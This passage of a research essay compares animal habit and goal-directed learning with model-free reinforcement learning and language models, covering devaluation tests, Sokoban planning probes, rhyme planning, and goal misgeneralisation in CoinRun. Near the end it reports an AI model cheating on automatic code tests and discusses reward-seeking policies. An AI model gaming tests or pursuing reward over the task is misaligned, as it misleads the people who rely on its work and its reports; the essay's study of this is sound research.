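A falls below B after five presses. With a learning rate of 0.01, this would take 47 presses. The value of A would fall just as fast in an extinction test, since a press that brings nothing also counts as 0.

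Training with GRPO leaves a policy with a high probability of pressing A, without storing the values 0.8 and 0.5. If nothing in its input shows that the food has gone bad, the policy keeps pressing A, and further training may not correct this. Suppose training resumes and the policy presses A in every trial of a group. Every press earns 0, which equals the group average, so the weights don't change. The policy starts to change only when a group includes a press of B that brings sugar water. It could therefore keep pressing A for far longer than the cached learner, for a reason unrelated to cached values.

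### Inferring the mechanism from behaviour

An agent can switch levers immediately after devaluation without using a model, or persist without relying on a cached value, so the test is less conclusive than it looks in the two-lever example.

As in Herd's example of the fridge, an extra cue can stand in for a prediction. If the cached learner has an input that shows whether food is currently good or bad, and is trained under both conditions, it will store two values for lever A, 0.8 when food is good and 0 when it is bad. It will then switch as promptly as the planner. O'Reilly, Nair and colleagues (2020) make a similar point about the brain in *How Sequential Interactive Processing Within Frontostriatal Loops Supports a Continuum of Habitual to Controlled Processing*. They see no principled reason why a model-free system shouldn't receive the animal's drives and goals as inputs, and they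 call the resulting behaviour goal-directed. On the stricter definition, which requires the agent to expect a particular outcome, the behaviour would only look goal-directed.

In *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015) used simulations to show how much such a learner can achieve. They simulated versions of the two-step task, in which a first choice usually leads to one place and occasionally to another. Researchers look for signs of planning in how people choose after an unusual transition. In a simplified version, one place gave a reward on 80% of visits and the other on 20%, and these rates swapped every 50 trials.

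One of their agents, called reward-as-cue, treats the outcome of the last trial as a cue for the next. The four possible cues are reward or no reward in either place, and the agent learns a separate cached value for each choice after each cue. It learns rules such as "after a reward in place *a*, choose the action that usually leads to *a*". These rules stay the same when the places swap, and the agent never predicts where an action will take it. Yet its choices from one trial to the next show the pattern that researchers take as the sign of planning.

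A longer record of trials distinguishes this agent from a planner, because only the most recent trial affects its choices, while a planner's choices also reflect earlier rewards. Akam and colleagues therefore built a latent-state agent, which keeps a running estimate of which place is currently better and uses a fixed rule to choose based on that estimate. It behaved much like the planner. When tuned to earn as much as possible, it also did about as well as the planner, which won a reward on 64.9% of trials, compared with 59.4% for an ordinary cached learner.

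Akam and colleagues could still separate the latent-state agent from the planner by checking which mathematical model better fitted each agent's choices. But they had ten simulated sessions of 10,000 trials for each agent, and they expect this to be harder with real subjects, who produce less data and may mix strategies. They accept that the running estimate is a kind of world model, although it doesn't predict what follows from an action. They suggest treating model-based and model-free learning as a spectrum. A later experiment, *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection*, blocked these shortcuts by occasionally reversing which action usually led to which state.

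The same problem is likely to be worse with language models, because an experimenter can tell the model in the prompt that the food is now worthless. The model could then switch to lever B immediately, either because of a prediction about food or because it has learned a response to such statements.

Conversely, an agent that persists may still be using a model. Garrett, Allan and Daw (2023), in *Model based control can give rise to devaluation insensitive choice*, simulated a learner that always plans and has no cached values. It sorts its experiences into contexts, learns a separate model for each, and plans with the model for whichever context it seems to be in.

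They tested this learner on a version of the rat experiment. It practised pressing a lever for pellets on either 30 or 60 trials, and then had 15 trials in which pellets led to illness. Control learners received pellets and illness separately. After 30 practice trials, the learners with the aversion pressed much less than the controls. After 60, the two groups no longer differed reliably, as with Adams's overtrained rats. After long experience of good pellets, a bad one is so surprising that the learner tends to assign it to a new context. When the lever returns, the learner infers that it is back in the old context, where pellets are still good. Given the two levers, it would calculate 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for A, the same value as the cached learner, and keep pressing.

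The simulated learners also refused pellets after both amounts of training, which is the usual check that the food has lost its value. They refused because being offered a pellet with no lever present resembled the illness trials more than the pressing trials. Garrett and colleagues also reproduced Bouton's finding that animals that acquire the aversion in a different chamber may reject the food but still press the lever as much as before.

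These simulations show that a planner could produce such results, not that rats produce them this way. Garrett and colleagues think that brains probably use simpler methods as well. They acknowledge that their account has more trouble with devaluation by satiety, since the animal is still full during the test and should be less inclined to press. The account also does poorly on contingency degradation. A learner that opened a new context when pressing stopped mattering would not expect pressing to bring food there, so it should press less. Getting the same result from illness, satiety and degradation is therefore stronger evidence for habit than getting it from illness alone.

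Carrying out a planned action sequence, as Balleine and Dezfouli propose, without checking along the way can also look like reliance on cached values in the two-step task. Morris and Cushman distinguished the two by replacing the task's all-or-nothing rewards with amounts from −5 to 5, and found that people both used action sequences and relied on cached values.

### One sentence under each meaning

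Consider the claim that "language models are trained model-free, so they act from habit".

If "model-free" describes training, the claim is that RL fine-tuning adjusts language models without an explicit model of their environment, so they act from habit. That description of training is true of PPO and GRPO, though it leaves out pretraining, which isn't reinforcement learning. But it doesn't follow that the models act from habit, because the update rule doesn't determine what the weights come to compute.

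Under the theory of habit, the argument becomes "language models choose by cached values learned from reward prediction errors, so they act from habit". This inference is much better, since an agent that relied only on such values would ignore devaluation until it had experienced the result, provided its inputs didn't reveal the change. But the premise lacks support, because GRPO has no critic and a policy trained with PPO doesn't use one when it chooses. A defender could turn to a broader version of the theory, also described by Garrett and colleagues, in which the brain stores the decision itself and not its value. A language model would fit that version if it only retrieved stored decisions, but the argument was supposed to show that it does.

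With the informal meaning, the claim becomes "language models react without predicting and comparing outcomes, so they act from habit". The premise now nearly restates the conclusion, and without the words "are trained", the claim also loses the only evidence the original sentence offered. Even if the premise is true, it doesn't establish the conclusion. A heuristic policy can respond to an outcome's loss of value if its training covered that loss, as the cached learner with the extra input does, and an action that stops when its outcome loses value isn't a habit.

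## Planning in networks trained by model-free methods

Researchers have studied whether small agents trained by model-free RL can plan, that is, choose actions by predicting and evaluating the consequences of possible future actions. If some can, model-free training can produce more than habit-like responses. Other researchers have looked for planning inside language models, where the evidence is more mixed.

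### The two-step task

Neuroscientists designed the two-step task to separate reliance on cached values from use of a model of the task. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues gave a version of it to a neural network in *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016). Each trial starts with a choice between two actions. Action 1 leads to place A 75% of the time (a common transition) and to place B 25% of the time (a rare transition), and action 2 does the reverse. One place gives a reward on 90% of visits and the other on 10%, and the agent has to discover which is which. If B is the better place, action 2 leads to a reward with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and action 1 with probability 0.30.

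Suppose an agent chooses action 1, lands in B by a rare transition and gets a reward. A learner with cached values raises its estimate for action 1, because a reward followed it, and tends to repeat it. A learner with a model raises its estimate of B's value and tends to switch to action 2, which leads to B more reliably. If there is no reward at B, the learner with cached values tends to abandon action 1, while the learner with a model tends to stay with it, because action 1 usually leads to A.

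| Last trial | Learner with cached values | Learner with a model |
|---|---|---|
| Common transition, reward | Repeats its choice | Repeats its choice |
| Common transition, no reward | Switches | Switches |
| Rare transition, reward | Repeats its choice | Switches |
| Rare transition, no reward | Switches | Repeats its choice |

Researchers count how often a subject repeats its choice in each of the four cases. The two learners' choices differ only after rare transitions.

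### Learning with fixed weights

Wang and colleagues used a small recurrent network, which carries some of its activity from one step to the next, so earlier events can affect later choices. They trained it with an actor-critic method, a policy-gradient method that uses a learned value estimate as its baseline. At each step the network received its current location, its previous action and the resulting reward. Each episode lasted ten trials, and the better place was picked at random at the start of the episode. After training, the researchers fixed the weights and tested the network on new episodes.

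The network behaved like the learner with a model. After a rare transition, it tended to switch its choice if it had been rewarded and repeat it if it had not. Its weights no longer changed, but it still adapted within each episode to whichever place was better.

This learning took place in the network's activity, which Wang and colleagues reset to the same state before each episode. Each reward entered the network as an input and changed its activity, which led to a different choice on the next trial. The weights determine how each combination of place, action and reward changes the activity, and training had adjusted them over many episodes so that these changes led to more reward. A slow training procedure had therefore produced a faster learning procedure that ran inside the network. When the researchers withheld the reward input, performance fell to chance.

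The learning procedure inside the network can be effective. In a simpler task, the agent chose between two options that paid off with unknown probabilities. After 20,000 training episodes, and with its weights fixed, the network did better than two standard hand-designed algorithms for such problems, though not as well as the best possible one. In another task with eleven options, one option paid little but revealed which of the others paid most. The trained agent chose it once, giving up some immediate reward, and then went straight to the best option. The informative option was the same in every episode, so the agent could have learned to choose it first as a fixed move, even though the behavior resembles foresight.

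In 2018, Wang and colleagues proposed that the prefrontal cortex works like such a network. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) reports that their model explained a range of findings, including model-based behaviour on the two-step task. *Been There, Done That* (2018) describes a similar network with an added memory for past episodes. In its version of the two-step task, a cue could remind the agent of a specific earlier trial, and the agent learned to combine that memory with its knowledge of the transitions.

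Wang and colleagues doubt that their original network was planning. They suspect that it worked like the agents Akam and colleagues simulated, which produce the same pattern without predicting where an action leads. The design of the task makes this plausible, because action 1 usually led to A in every training and test episode. The network therefore only had to keep track of which place was currently better and apply a fixed rule linking each place to an action. The result shows that a network trained by a model-free method need not behave like a learner with cached values, but it is weak evidence of planning.

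### Extra thinking time in Sokoban

Sokoban is a better test because a fixed rule of that kind won't solve it. The player of this computer puzzle pushes boxes around a small grid with walls, onto marked target squares. The player can't pull a box, so a box pushed into the wrong corner stays there and makes the puzzle unsolvable. A good first move often depends on what the player will need to do twenty moves later.

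Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, used an actor-critic method to train agents on 900,000 Sokoban levels. Their main network had no built-in model of the game and no search procedure. After a billion steps of training, it solved 99% of levels it hadn't seen, compared with 84% for a network designed to simulate future moves. It had trained only on levels with four boxes, but its success rate dropped by just 3.5% on levels with seven.

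Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour. They argued that a planner should cope with new situations, learn from fairly little data and perform better with more time to compute. To test whether extra time helped, they made trained agents stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level. The agents received no new information about the puzzle while they waited, but their networks kept running. On levels that a simpler agent had failed to solve in ten attempts, performance improved by about 5%. A plainer recurrent network did not improve with the extra time.

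A lookup table gives the same answer however long it has, so the improvement from waiting suggests a computation that continues over several steps. It doesn't show what that computation is. A network might just need time to spread information across the board before its learned reactions work properly.

### Inside a Sokoban agent

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) examined the internal activity of an agent of the same design, which played on an 8 × 8 board with four boxes. The network has three recurrent layers, and each layer stores 32 numbers for every square of the board. All three layers run three times before each move, and each run is called a tick. One output then scores the possible moves, and another estimates future reward for use in training. After training on 250 million transitions, each a move and its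 result, the agent solved 97.3% of new levels.

Bush and colleagues guessed that an agent planning in Sokoban would track two things for each square. The first is the direction from which the agent will later step onto the square, if it does. The second is the direction in which the agent will later push a box off the square, if it does. Each can be up, down, left, right or never. The correct values depend on the agent's later moves, so the researchers could fill them in only after the level had ended.

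They then trained linear probes to predict these values from the network's activity. A linear probe is a simple classifier that computes a weighted sum of its inputs, using learned weights, so it can do little calculation itself. For comparison, they trained other probes on the board itself. Each score below is an average over the five values, so a probe can't score well by answering "never" for every square. A perfect score is 1, and the ranges cover the network's three layers.

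| What the probe reads | Agent's future steps | Future box pushes |
|---|---|---|
| One square of the board | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| The network's numbers for that square | 0.80–0.86 | 0.87–0.93 |
| A 3 × 3 patch of the board | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| The network's numbers for that patch | 0.88–0.90 | 0.94–0.95 |

A single square of the board contains very little information, so the comparison in the first two rows is a fairly weak test. But the network's activations for one square also predicted the future much better than a whole patch of the board did. The researchers also tested whether the agent stores an ordered list of its next moves. Probes for the move it would make a given number of steps later did only slightly better than probes that read the board. The agent seems to store its plan more as directions attached to squares of the board than as a list of moves.

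Bush and colleagues used the probes to draw these arrows at each tick and watch them change. Routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, several at a time, until they met. Sometimes the arrows first traced an obvious route that was blocked and then changed to a longer one that worked. At other times, the network reassigned boxes to different targets. When the researchers made the agent wait for five steps, the arrows predicted its eventual actions with steadily increasing accuracy. This may explain the gain from thinking time that Guez and colleagues had found.

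Specially designed levels show the process most clearly. A box stands next to a target at the entrance to a corridor, and another box and target are at the far end. Pushing the near box onto its target earns an immediate reward but seals the corridor. Without extra time, the agent often made this mistake. During forced waiting, the arrows extended back from the far end of the corridor, and once they reached the entrance, the agent's planned first move changed to pushing the near box out of the way. The agent needed more waiting when the corridor was longer. It solved at least half of the levels with the shortest corridors without waiting, but needed three steps of waiting to do so with the longest.

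A probe can find information that a network never uses, so Bush and colleagues also altered the plans. They built levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They edited the network's activations to mark the short route as "never" and to add an arrow at the start of the long one. They counted an edit as successful if the agent solved the level by the long route. The routes were paths for the agent in some levels and for a box in others. For comparison, they made edits of similar size using probes with random weights.

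| Layer edited | Agent's route, trained probe | Agent's route, random probe | Box's route, trained probe | Box's route, random probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The arrows therefore affect what the agent does. The results for boxes are weaker, and random edits sometimes worked too, though their success varied widely from one random probe to another. Much of the effect also came from marking the short route as "never", especially for the agent's own path. Edits could help the agent as well as mislead it. In a related set of corridor levels that it never solved without waiting, the right edits let it succeed immediately.

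### Whether this counts as planning

Bush and colleagues say that an agent plans if it forms possible sequences of future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. Earlier definitions in RL also required an explicit model of the environment, which the agent in their study lacks. Dropping that requirement could make the definition too broad, since almost any competent network contains some information about what it will do next.

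The definition excludes the main alternatives, because neither a learner with cached values nor Akam's agent predicts where its actions will lead. The Sokoban agent represents where the boxes will go, and editing that representation changes where they actually go. This is good evidence that the plans exist and guide action.

The evidence that the agent evaluates its plans is weaker. It consists largely of the corridor levels and selected examples in which a better route replaces a bad one. A network could produce this result by extending arrows from both ends and erasing any that run into a wall, without comparing the results of different plans. But the agent normally takes the shorter of two workable routes, so it does more than check whether a route is possible. Bush and colleagues describe the arrows and the board-shaped grid that holds them as a kind of learned, implicit model of the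 environment, which seems reasonable for such a simple game.

Bush and colleagues cite a definition from neuroscience in which planning means choosing actions by how desirable their outcomes are. That definition is adequate for planning, but goal-directed action also requires that the agent currently wants the outcome. In Sokoban, the desirable outcome never varies, because every level the agent has played rewarded it for putting boxes on targets. The experiments show that the agent plans how to get the boxes there, but they can't show whether it does so because of what a box on a target is worth.

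The network's design may also have made planning easier to learn. Its layers have the same shape as the board, and it runs several times before each move. Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in a network without recurrence that played Sokoban, and in an agent of the original design that played a simplified Pac-Man. They say it is still unknown whether a general-purpose agent can learn to plan in an environment that doesn't suit it as well.

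### Rhymes in language models

Language models learn mostly by predicting text, so planning inside them is weaker evidence about model-free RL. It is still relevant to whether a network that was never given a planner can acquire one. Rhyme is a convenient test because a poet who thinks of the rhyming word early can write the rest of the line to lead up to it.

The best-known evidence comes from Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), a study of the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Maar, Paperno and colleagues describe its main example in *What's the plan?* (2026). Given a first line about a man who saw a carrot and had to grab it, the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Anthropic's researchers found activity representing "rabbit" at the end of the first line, before the model began the second. When they suppressed this activity, the model wrote "His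 hunger was a powerful habit", changing the middle of the line as well as its ending. Maar and colleagues point out that the study used few examples and that outsiders can't repeat it because the model is closed.

They therefore tested 23 open models with a simpler method. They averaged a model's activity at the end of lines with one rhyme, subtracted the average for lines with another, and added the difference to the model's activity as it read a new first line. The model then usually rhymed with the new sound about as often as it normally rhymed. The words leading up to the rhyme also changed. One model wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing" without steering, and "Soaring above bathed in a golden light" when steered towards words like "night".

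To test whether the earlier words prepared for the rhyme, Maar and colleagues deleted the first line and the final word, then had the model complete the remaining text. It produced a word with the intended rhyme more often than chance. They conclude that implicit planning is universal in language models, even small ones with a billion weights.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set a stricter standard and found much less planning. They count a model as planning only if it represents a future word and that representation both causes the model to write the word and shapes the text leading up to it. Of the five Qwen-3 models they studied, the largest, with 14 billion parameters, passed a simple version of this test. Asked to continue "Someone who handles financial records is", it represented "accountant" before writing "an", and suppressing that representation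 made "an" less likely. Smaller models often wrote "a", though some contained weaker traces of the same mechanism.

Rhyming couplets gave a different result. Hanna and Ameisen could make the larger models switch to a new rhyme, but the new lines led up to that rhyme no better than the original lines did. The models seemed to begin the second line with little information about how it would end. Near the end of the line, they retrieved the rhyme sound from the first line. Only a minority of couplets showed signs that the model had prepared a short phrase, such as "in the night".

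The two studies cover some of the same models, and their conclusions differ partly because their tests differ. Maar and colleagues tested whether a finished line leads to its rhyme more often than chance. Hanna and Ameisen tested whether changing the planned rhyme produces a line that suits the new rhyme better than the old line did. The first test is easier, and a model could pass it by adjusting a few words as it nears the rhyme.

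Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, offer another reason for caution. They studied 14 models from three families, focusing on the line break, where Anthropic had found the plan for "rabbit". In the larger models, a probe could read information about the coming rhyme there. Ma and Rui then replaced the activity at the line break with activity from a poem that had a different rhyme. This changed the rhyme in up to 63% of attempts in Gemma-3-27B, but had almost no effect in the other models, including a Llama model with 70 billion weights. Those models kept using the last word of the first line as they wrote, rather than the information at the line break.

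In most of the models Maar and colleagues tested, steering worked well only on the last word of the first line, where it may have changed the word the model had to rhyme with. A model that writes "night" to rhyme with "fright" is responding to a word already in the text. Evidence that models store a plan at the line break and then use it is limited to a few models, including Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemma-3-27B. However, Ma and Rui used only five pairs of prompts, and none of these studies covers the most capable models of late 2026 or examines plans that a model writes out before acting.

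Hanna and Ameisen suggest a reason why pretraining might produce so little planning. If the model wrongly predicts "a" before "accountant" during pretraining, the training text supplies "an" anyway, so the mistake does not affect the next prediction. In RL fine-tuning, the model has to continue from its own mistakes, so this training may encourage planning more. If this hypothesis is right, training by reward could make language models less habit-like, which is the opposite of what the argument from animal habits implies.

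### Planning as a learned routine

A sceptic can accept all the Sokoban results and still say that the agent has only learned a routine of drawing arrows between boxes and targets, which it carries out whenever it sees a Sokoban board. Bush and colleagues call the procedure domain-specific and note that it suits Sokoban unusually well because boxes and targets are obvious places to start a search. Other results fit this description. Wang and colleagues found that agents trained on pairs of options with linked payoffs did worse on pairs with independent payoffs. Hanna and Ameisen found that a model could plan for "an" but fail to plan for a rhyme, and that it used different mechanisms for different tasks.

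People also learn how to plan. A chess player learns methods of calculation through practice and may start using them automatically at the sight of a board, but still chooses moves by their predicted results. How someone acquired the method that selected an action therefore doesn't determine whether the action is a habit. Balleine and Dezfouli propose that in animals, goal-directed control triggers habitual sequences. The reverse could apply here, with a habit triggering a procedure that predicts outcomes.

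The Sokoban agent's moves respond to changes in where they lead, though not always. Bush and colleagues added walls in the middle of a level to block a planned route, and gave five examples in which the agent found another. When they removed walls to open a shorter route, the agent took it in three of their five examples and kept to its old plan in the other two. They suggest that it may treat some routes as finished and stop searching. The objection is a good reason not to expect this agent to plan outside puzzles of this kind, but a less convincing reason to call its individual moves habits.

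None of the experiments described here is a devaluation test, which changes what an outcome is worth. Moving a wall changes only how to reach the outcome. In the two-step task, the value of each place varies, but the network finds this out from the rewards that follow its own choices, and an extinction test withholds that feedback. In the rhyme experiments, researchers changed the model's target word but didn't test whether it would give up a rhyme that had become pointless.

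The Sokoban agent might well fail a devaluation test. Suppose it now lost a point for each box on a target instead of gaining one. Its input shows walls, boxes, targets and its own position, but no rewards, and its weights are fixed after training. It therefore could not learn about the change, and would presumably keep planning efficient routes to the targets. It would still be planning, but its actions would not depend on the current value of their outcome. However, comparing it with Adams and Dickinson's rats would be unfair, because the rats had learned that the food was bad before the test. A fair test needs an agent that can learn about the loss of value without first taking the action, as a language model can by reading about it in its context.

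## Innate reward in animals and training objectives in AI

A devaluation test requires a subject that wants something and a way to make it want that thing less. A hungry rat's body provides both, but a trained network has no body, and the reward that shaped it comes from outside the network. An experimenter must therefore first decide what could lose value for the network.

### How the body sets the worth of an outcome

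Sugar is rewarding to a rat without any learning because of the rat's innate reward circuitry, the evolved brain systems that make things like food rewarding and things like pain aversive. The state of the body changes how rewarding each outcome is. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* explains that food is more rewarding to a hungry animal and warmth to a cold one, and that even nasty seawater becomes rewarding to an animal short of salt.

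These circuits keep working while the animal acts. Robke, Arbab and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Driven Adaptations of Mesolimbic Dopamine Release*, measured dopamine in rats that had learned that a cue meant food. Once the rats had eaten their fill, the cue triggered less dopamine release, even before they had experienced the cue and the unwanted food together again.

Robinson and Berridge (2013) showed how sudden such a change can be in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*. They trained 12 rats with levers that slid out of the wall, each with its own sound. After one lever appeared, a tube put a solution about three times as salty as seawater into the rat's mouth. After another lever, the rat received sugar water, and after a third, it received nothing. The solutions arrived whatever the rats did. After at least 50 pairings, the rats approached and nibbled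 the sugar lever but turned away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the opposite wall.

The experimenters then injected the rats with drugs that imitate the brain's signals of salt shortage, which the rats had never experienced. The next day they presented the levers without any solution. The first time the salt lever appeared, the rats approached, sniffed and nibbled it, and they pushed it down more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. Their behaviour towards the other two levers didn't change. Later that day the rats tasted the salt again and showed signs of liking it, but this didn't make the lever more attractive. Several days later, when the rats were no longer short of salt, the lever partly repelled them again.

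A cached value can't explain this result. The lever's stored value was negative, and nothing had happened since to raise it. The rats also couldn't have learned from experience that the lever was worth more when they were short of salt, because they had never been short of salt before. They must have remembered that the lever meant a salty taste and combined this memory with their present need.

However, approaching a lever that signals salt differs from acting to get salt. Robinson and Berridge note that in earlier experiments, salt-deprived rats did not take actions that would bring them salt until they had tasted it while deprived. This fits Balleine and colleagues' finding that rats cut back on the first action in a chain only after tasting the devalued sugar water again. But Robinson and Berridge also cite a report that salt shortage directly increased pressing on a lever associated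 with salt. On balance, a bodily need seems to immediately change how strongly a cue attracts an animal, but it may not change a chosen action until the animal has tasted the outcome in that state.

The rats may not have needed to plan, either. Millidge, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Bases*, propose that the brain stores a separate value for each kind of reward and weights it by current need:

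V(x) = Σ mᵢ Vᵢ(x)

Here x is the situation, Vᵢ(x) is the stored value for one kind of reward, such as salt or sugar, and mᵢ is a weight reflecting how much the animal currently needs that reward. Suppose the salt lever has a stored salt value of 1 and a sugar value of 0. If the weight on salt is normally −1, the lever is worth −1. If a shortage raises the weight to +1, the lever is immediately worth +1, with no new learning or simulation of the future. Millidge and colleagues point out that even fruit flies, which have no cortex, adjust their behaviour to their bodily state. Their test of the theory used recordings of only 19 neurons from one monkey, and they call it preliminary.

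The brain mechanism is also uncertain. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that dopamine neurons' response to salt depends on the body's sodium level, but that blocking dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens, a region central to motivation, had no effect on salt appetite.

### Byrnes's learning and steering subsystems

Steven Byrnes's general account of the brain centers on how innate circuits guide learning. *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems* divides the brain into a Learning Subsystem and a Steering Subsystem. The Learning Subsystem makes up more than 90% of the brain and includes the cortex, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. Its outputs are useless early in life, and it becomes competent through experience. The Steering Subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains responses that the genome specifies.

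The steering part sends reward signals to the learning part. When the body is short of food, for example, the steering part produces a feeling of hunger and starts to reward the cortex for getting food. According to Byrnes, squirrels and people have roughly similar learning algorithms, but each learns behavior that suits its own species because their reward signals differ. The steering part can also act by itself. Mice apparently have a brainstem circuit that detects birds overhead and connects directly to another that makes them run.

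Byrnes argues that an innate reaction can't depend on anything the cortex has learned, because the genome can't specify in advance which neurons will represent it. The mouse's reaction to birds therefore needs a simple detector separate from the visual cortex. For the same reason, the steering part of the brain has no concept of debt or popularity. A person's wish to get out of debt comes from a complicated interaction between innate drives and learned ideas, so Byrnes doesn't count it as an innate drive.

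Much of this is disputed. The division resembles the triune brain, a discredited theory from the 1960s and 1970s that put a "lizard brain" at the bottom, an emotional layer above it and the neocortex on top. Byrnes also rejects that theory, and replies that the earliest vertebrates already had simple versions of both subsystems, so neither is the "old" brain. Anyone who thinks evolution builds a lot of specific knowledge into the cortex will also reject the claim that the cortex learns from scratch. Other critics doubt that learning from innate reward can explain desires such as wanting one's children to succeed. People who accept the division can also disagree about its implications. Jeff Hawkins has a similar picture of the brain but argues that advanced AI poses no risk of catastrophic accidents, and Byrnes disagrees.

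The comparison with AI requires only that innate systems register the body's needs and change what an animal wants while it is acting, whatever their exact anatomy. The salt experiment is good evidence that they do.

### What a training objective does

Byrnes likens the brain's reward signals to those in machine learning, where the same algorithm can learn chess or Go depending on the reward it gets. The comparison holds fairly well during training. But innate reward circuitry also affects what an animal wants at a given moment, which a training objective normally doesn't do for a model.

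The score that a language model's answer receives during RL fine-tuning is usually not an input to the model. It affects the model only by changing the weights, so deleting the scoring program after deployment would not change the model's answers. The rats' behaviour, by contrast, changed within a day of the injections, with no training in between.

### Turner's argument about reward

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the AI alignment researcher Alex Turner argued for the stronger conclusion that RL will not generally produce agents whose main aim is reward. Many people had expected a sufficiently capable RL agent to pursue reward for its own sake, perhaps by seizing control of whatever supplies it. Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward.

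Suppose someone trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led to the action, and these are probably about rubbish and bins. The robot may later learn that the button affects its training, but this knowledge gives it no motive to press the button, because training has never strengthened a decision aimed at getting the button pressed. It may even have a reason not to press the button, since doing so would reinforce button-pressing and the robot would end up putting less rubbish away.

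Turner responds to the objection that training selects for agents that earn a lot of reward by arguing that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training equally favours pursuing reward, reaching the goal and reaching red objects. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but most people don't make that their aim. Some mathematical results do guarantee that an RL algorithm will find the policy with the most reward, but Turner says their conditions fail in practice, because an agent that tried every possible action would soon destroy itself.

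Real rewards are also imperfect, which gives critics a better reply. If human raters sometimes prefer a confident wrong answer, a policy that optimises for their approval will score higher than one that optimises for correctness. Once a network can distinguish the two, training should tend to favour the first policy. Turner responds that a higher score is a reason to expect such a policy but doesn't explain how a network that has never represented reward would begin to pursue it. This response is weaker for language models, which learn about reward and grading from text before RL fine-tuning starts. The original essay did not analyse pretrained models, and Turner has since accepted that RL could strengthen their existing computations about reward.

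Olli Järviniemi, who reviewed the essay favourably, now thinks some forms of reward-seeking are very likely, and gives the example of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model that cheated on automatic tests of its code. Such cheating earns reward without completing the task. But the model may cheat because it expects to be scored, or because training reinforced the trick and a coding task now triggers it. Devaluation was designed to distinguish between the same two kinds of explanation for a rat's lever-pressing.

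Another objection is that reward is the optimization target for a broad range of RL algorithms. *When is reward ever the optimization target* attributes this view to the writer gwern. A clear example is an agent that searches ahead for the moves with the highest predicted reward. Turner later added a note restricting his essay to model-free policy-gradient methods such as PPO.

Training an agent with reward does not, by itself, make the agent pursue reward. This modest version of the claim holds despite all these replies.

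### What the CoinRun agents learned

The standard illustration of this point is now dated, since it used small networks playing simple video games. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used PPO to train agents on CoinRun, a game in which the player starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin, which was always at the far right during training. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agents still handled the obstacles well but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

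The agents received the screen as input, so they had the information they needed to reach the coin. The critic, which PPO trains alongside the policy, gave high values to the end of the level whether or not a coin was visible, and the highest values when the agent was touching the end wall. When the researchers made that wall permeable, the agents that reached it ran straight through in all 114 cases. Neither the policy nor the critic had learned to treat the coin as the goal, since the policy had learned to move right and the critic had learned to value the wall.

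Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that an agent's abilities carry over to a new situation but its intended goal does not. To define it, they compare two explanations of the agent's path, τ:

p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ)

The left side is the probability of the path if the agent is pursuing some reward, and the right side is its probability if the agent is a device following some fixed rule. In a small grid world, the probability of being goal-directed was 0.9999 for a policy that kept going to the goal's old location. It was 0.07 for a policy that had memorised a route and got stuck when its starting point changed.

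This measure helps distinguish competent behaviour from breakdown, but it doesn't separate goal-directed action from habit as neuroscience defines them. A well-practised habit can look much like the pursuit of a goal until the goal loses its value. Moving the coin changed where the reward was, but not the value to the agent of reaching the end of the level. The CoinRun result therefore shows that the agents weren't pursuing the coin, but it can't show whether they were pursuing the end of the level or had simply learned to run right. Langosco and colleagues say that their work doesn't demonstrate that the agents learned an internal optimisation process.

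Another of their tasks is closer to the animal experiments, because agents kept up a behavior that had helped them earn reward in training but no longer did. Agents earned reward for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, so half of the keys were useless. The agents still went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes an agent spent the rest of an episode trying to pick up the keys shown in its own inventory at the corner of the screen.

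Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. Later work has made such failures more predictable. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the CoinRun experiment and found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could then find them anywhere. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that ordinary training for the highest average reward is vulnerable to these failures when situations that distinguish the intended goal from its substitute are rare enough. It proposes minimising the agent's worst expected regret instead, where regret is the gap between the best achievable reward and the reward the agent gets. With this method, a rare situation still affects training if the agent does badly in it.

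Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied what agents prefer after training. They trained 108 agents to find coloured shapes in mazes, most of them on one object and then another, and tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects. They gave every object a score for each agent and predicted its choices from the difference:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

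Scores fitted to some of the pairs correctly predicted the more popular object in about 90% of the others, although nothing in training required this consistency. Agents also continued to favour features of the first object after training on the second, even when the second object lacked those features. So an agent's preferences can be consistent and lasting without matching its latest training objective. Brown and Young did not test whether an agent would abandon an object that had lost its value, so these preferences could still come from a heuristic policy.

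### What there is to devalue

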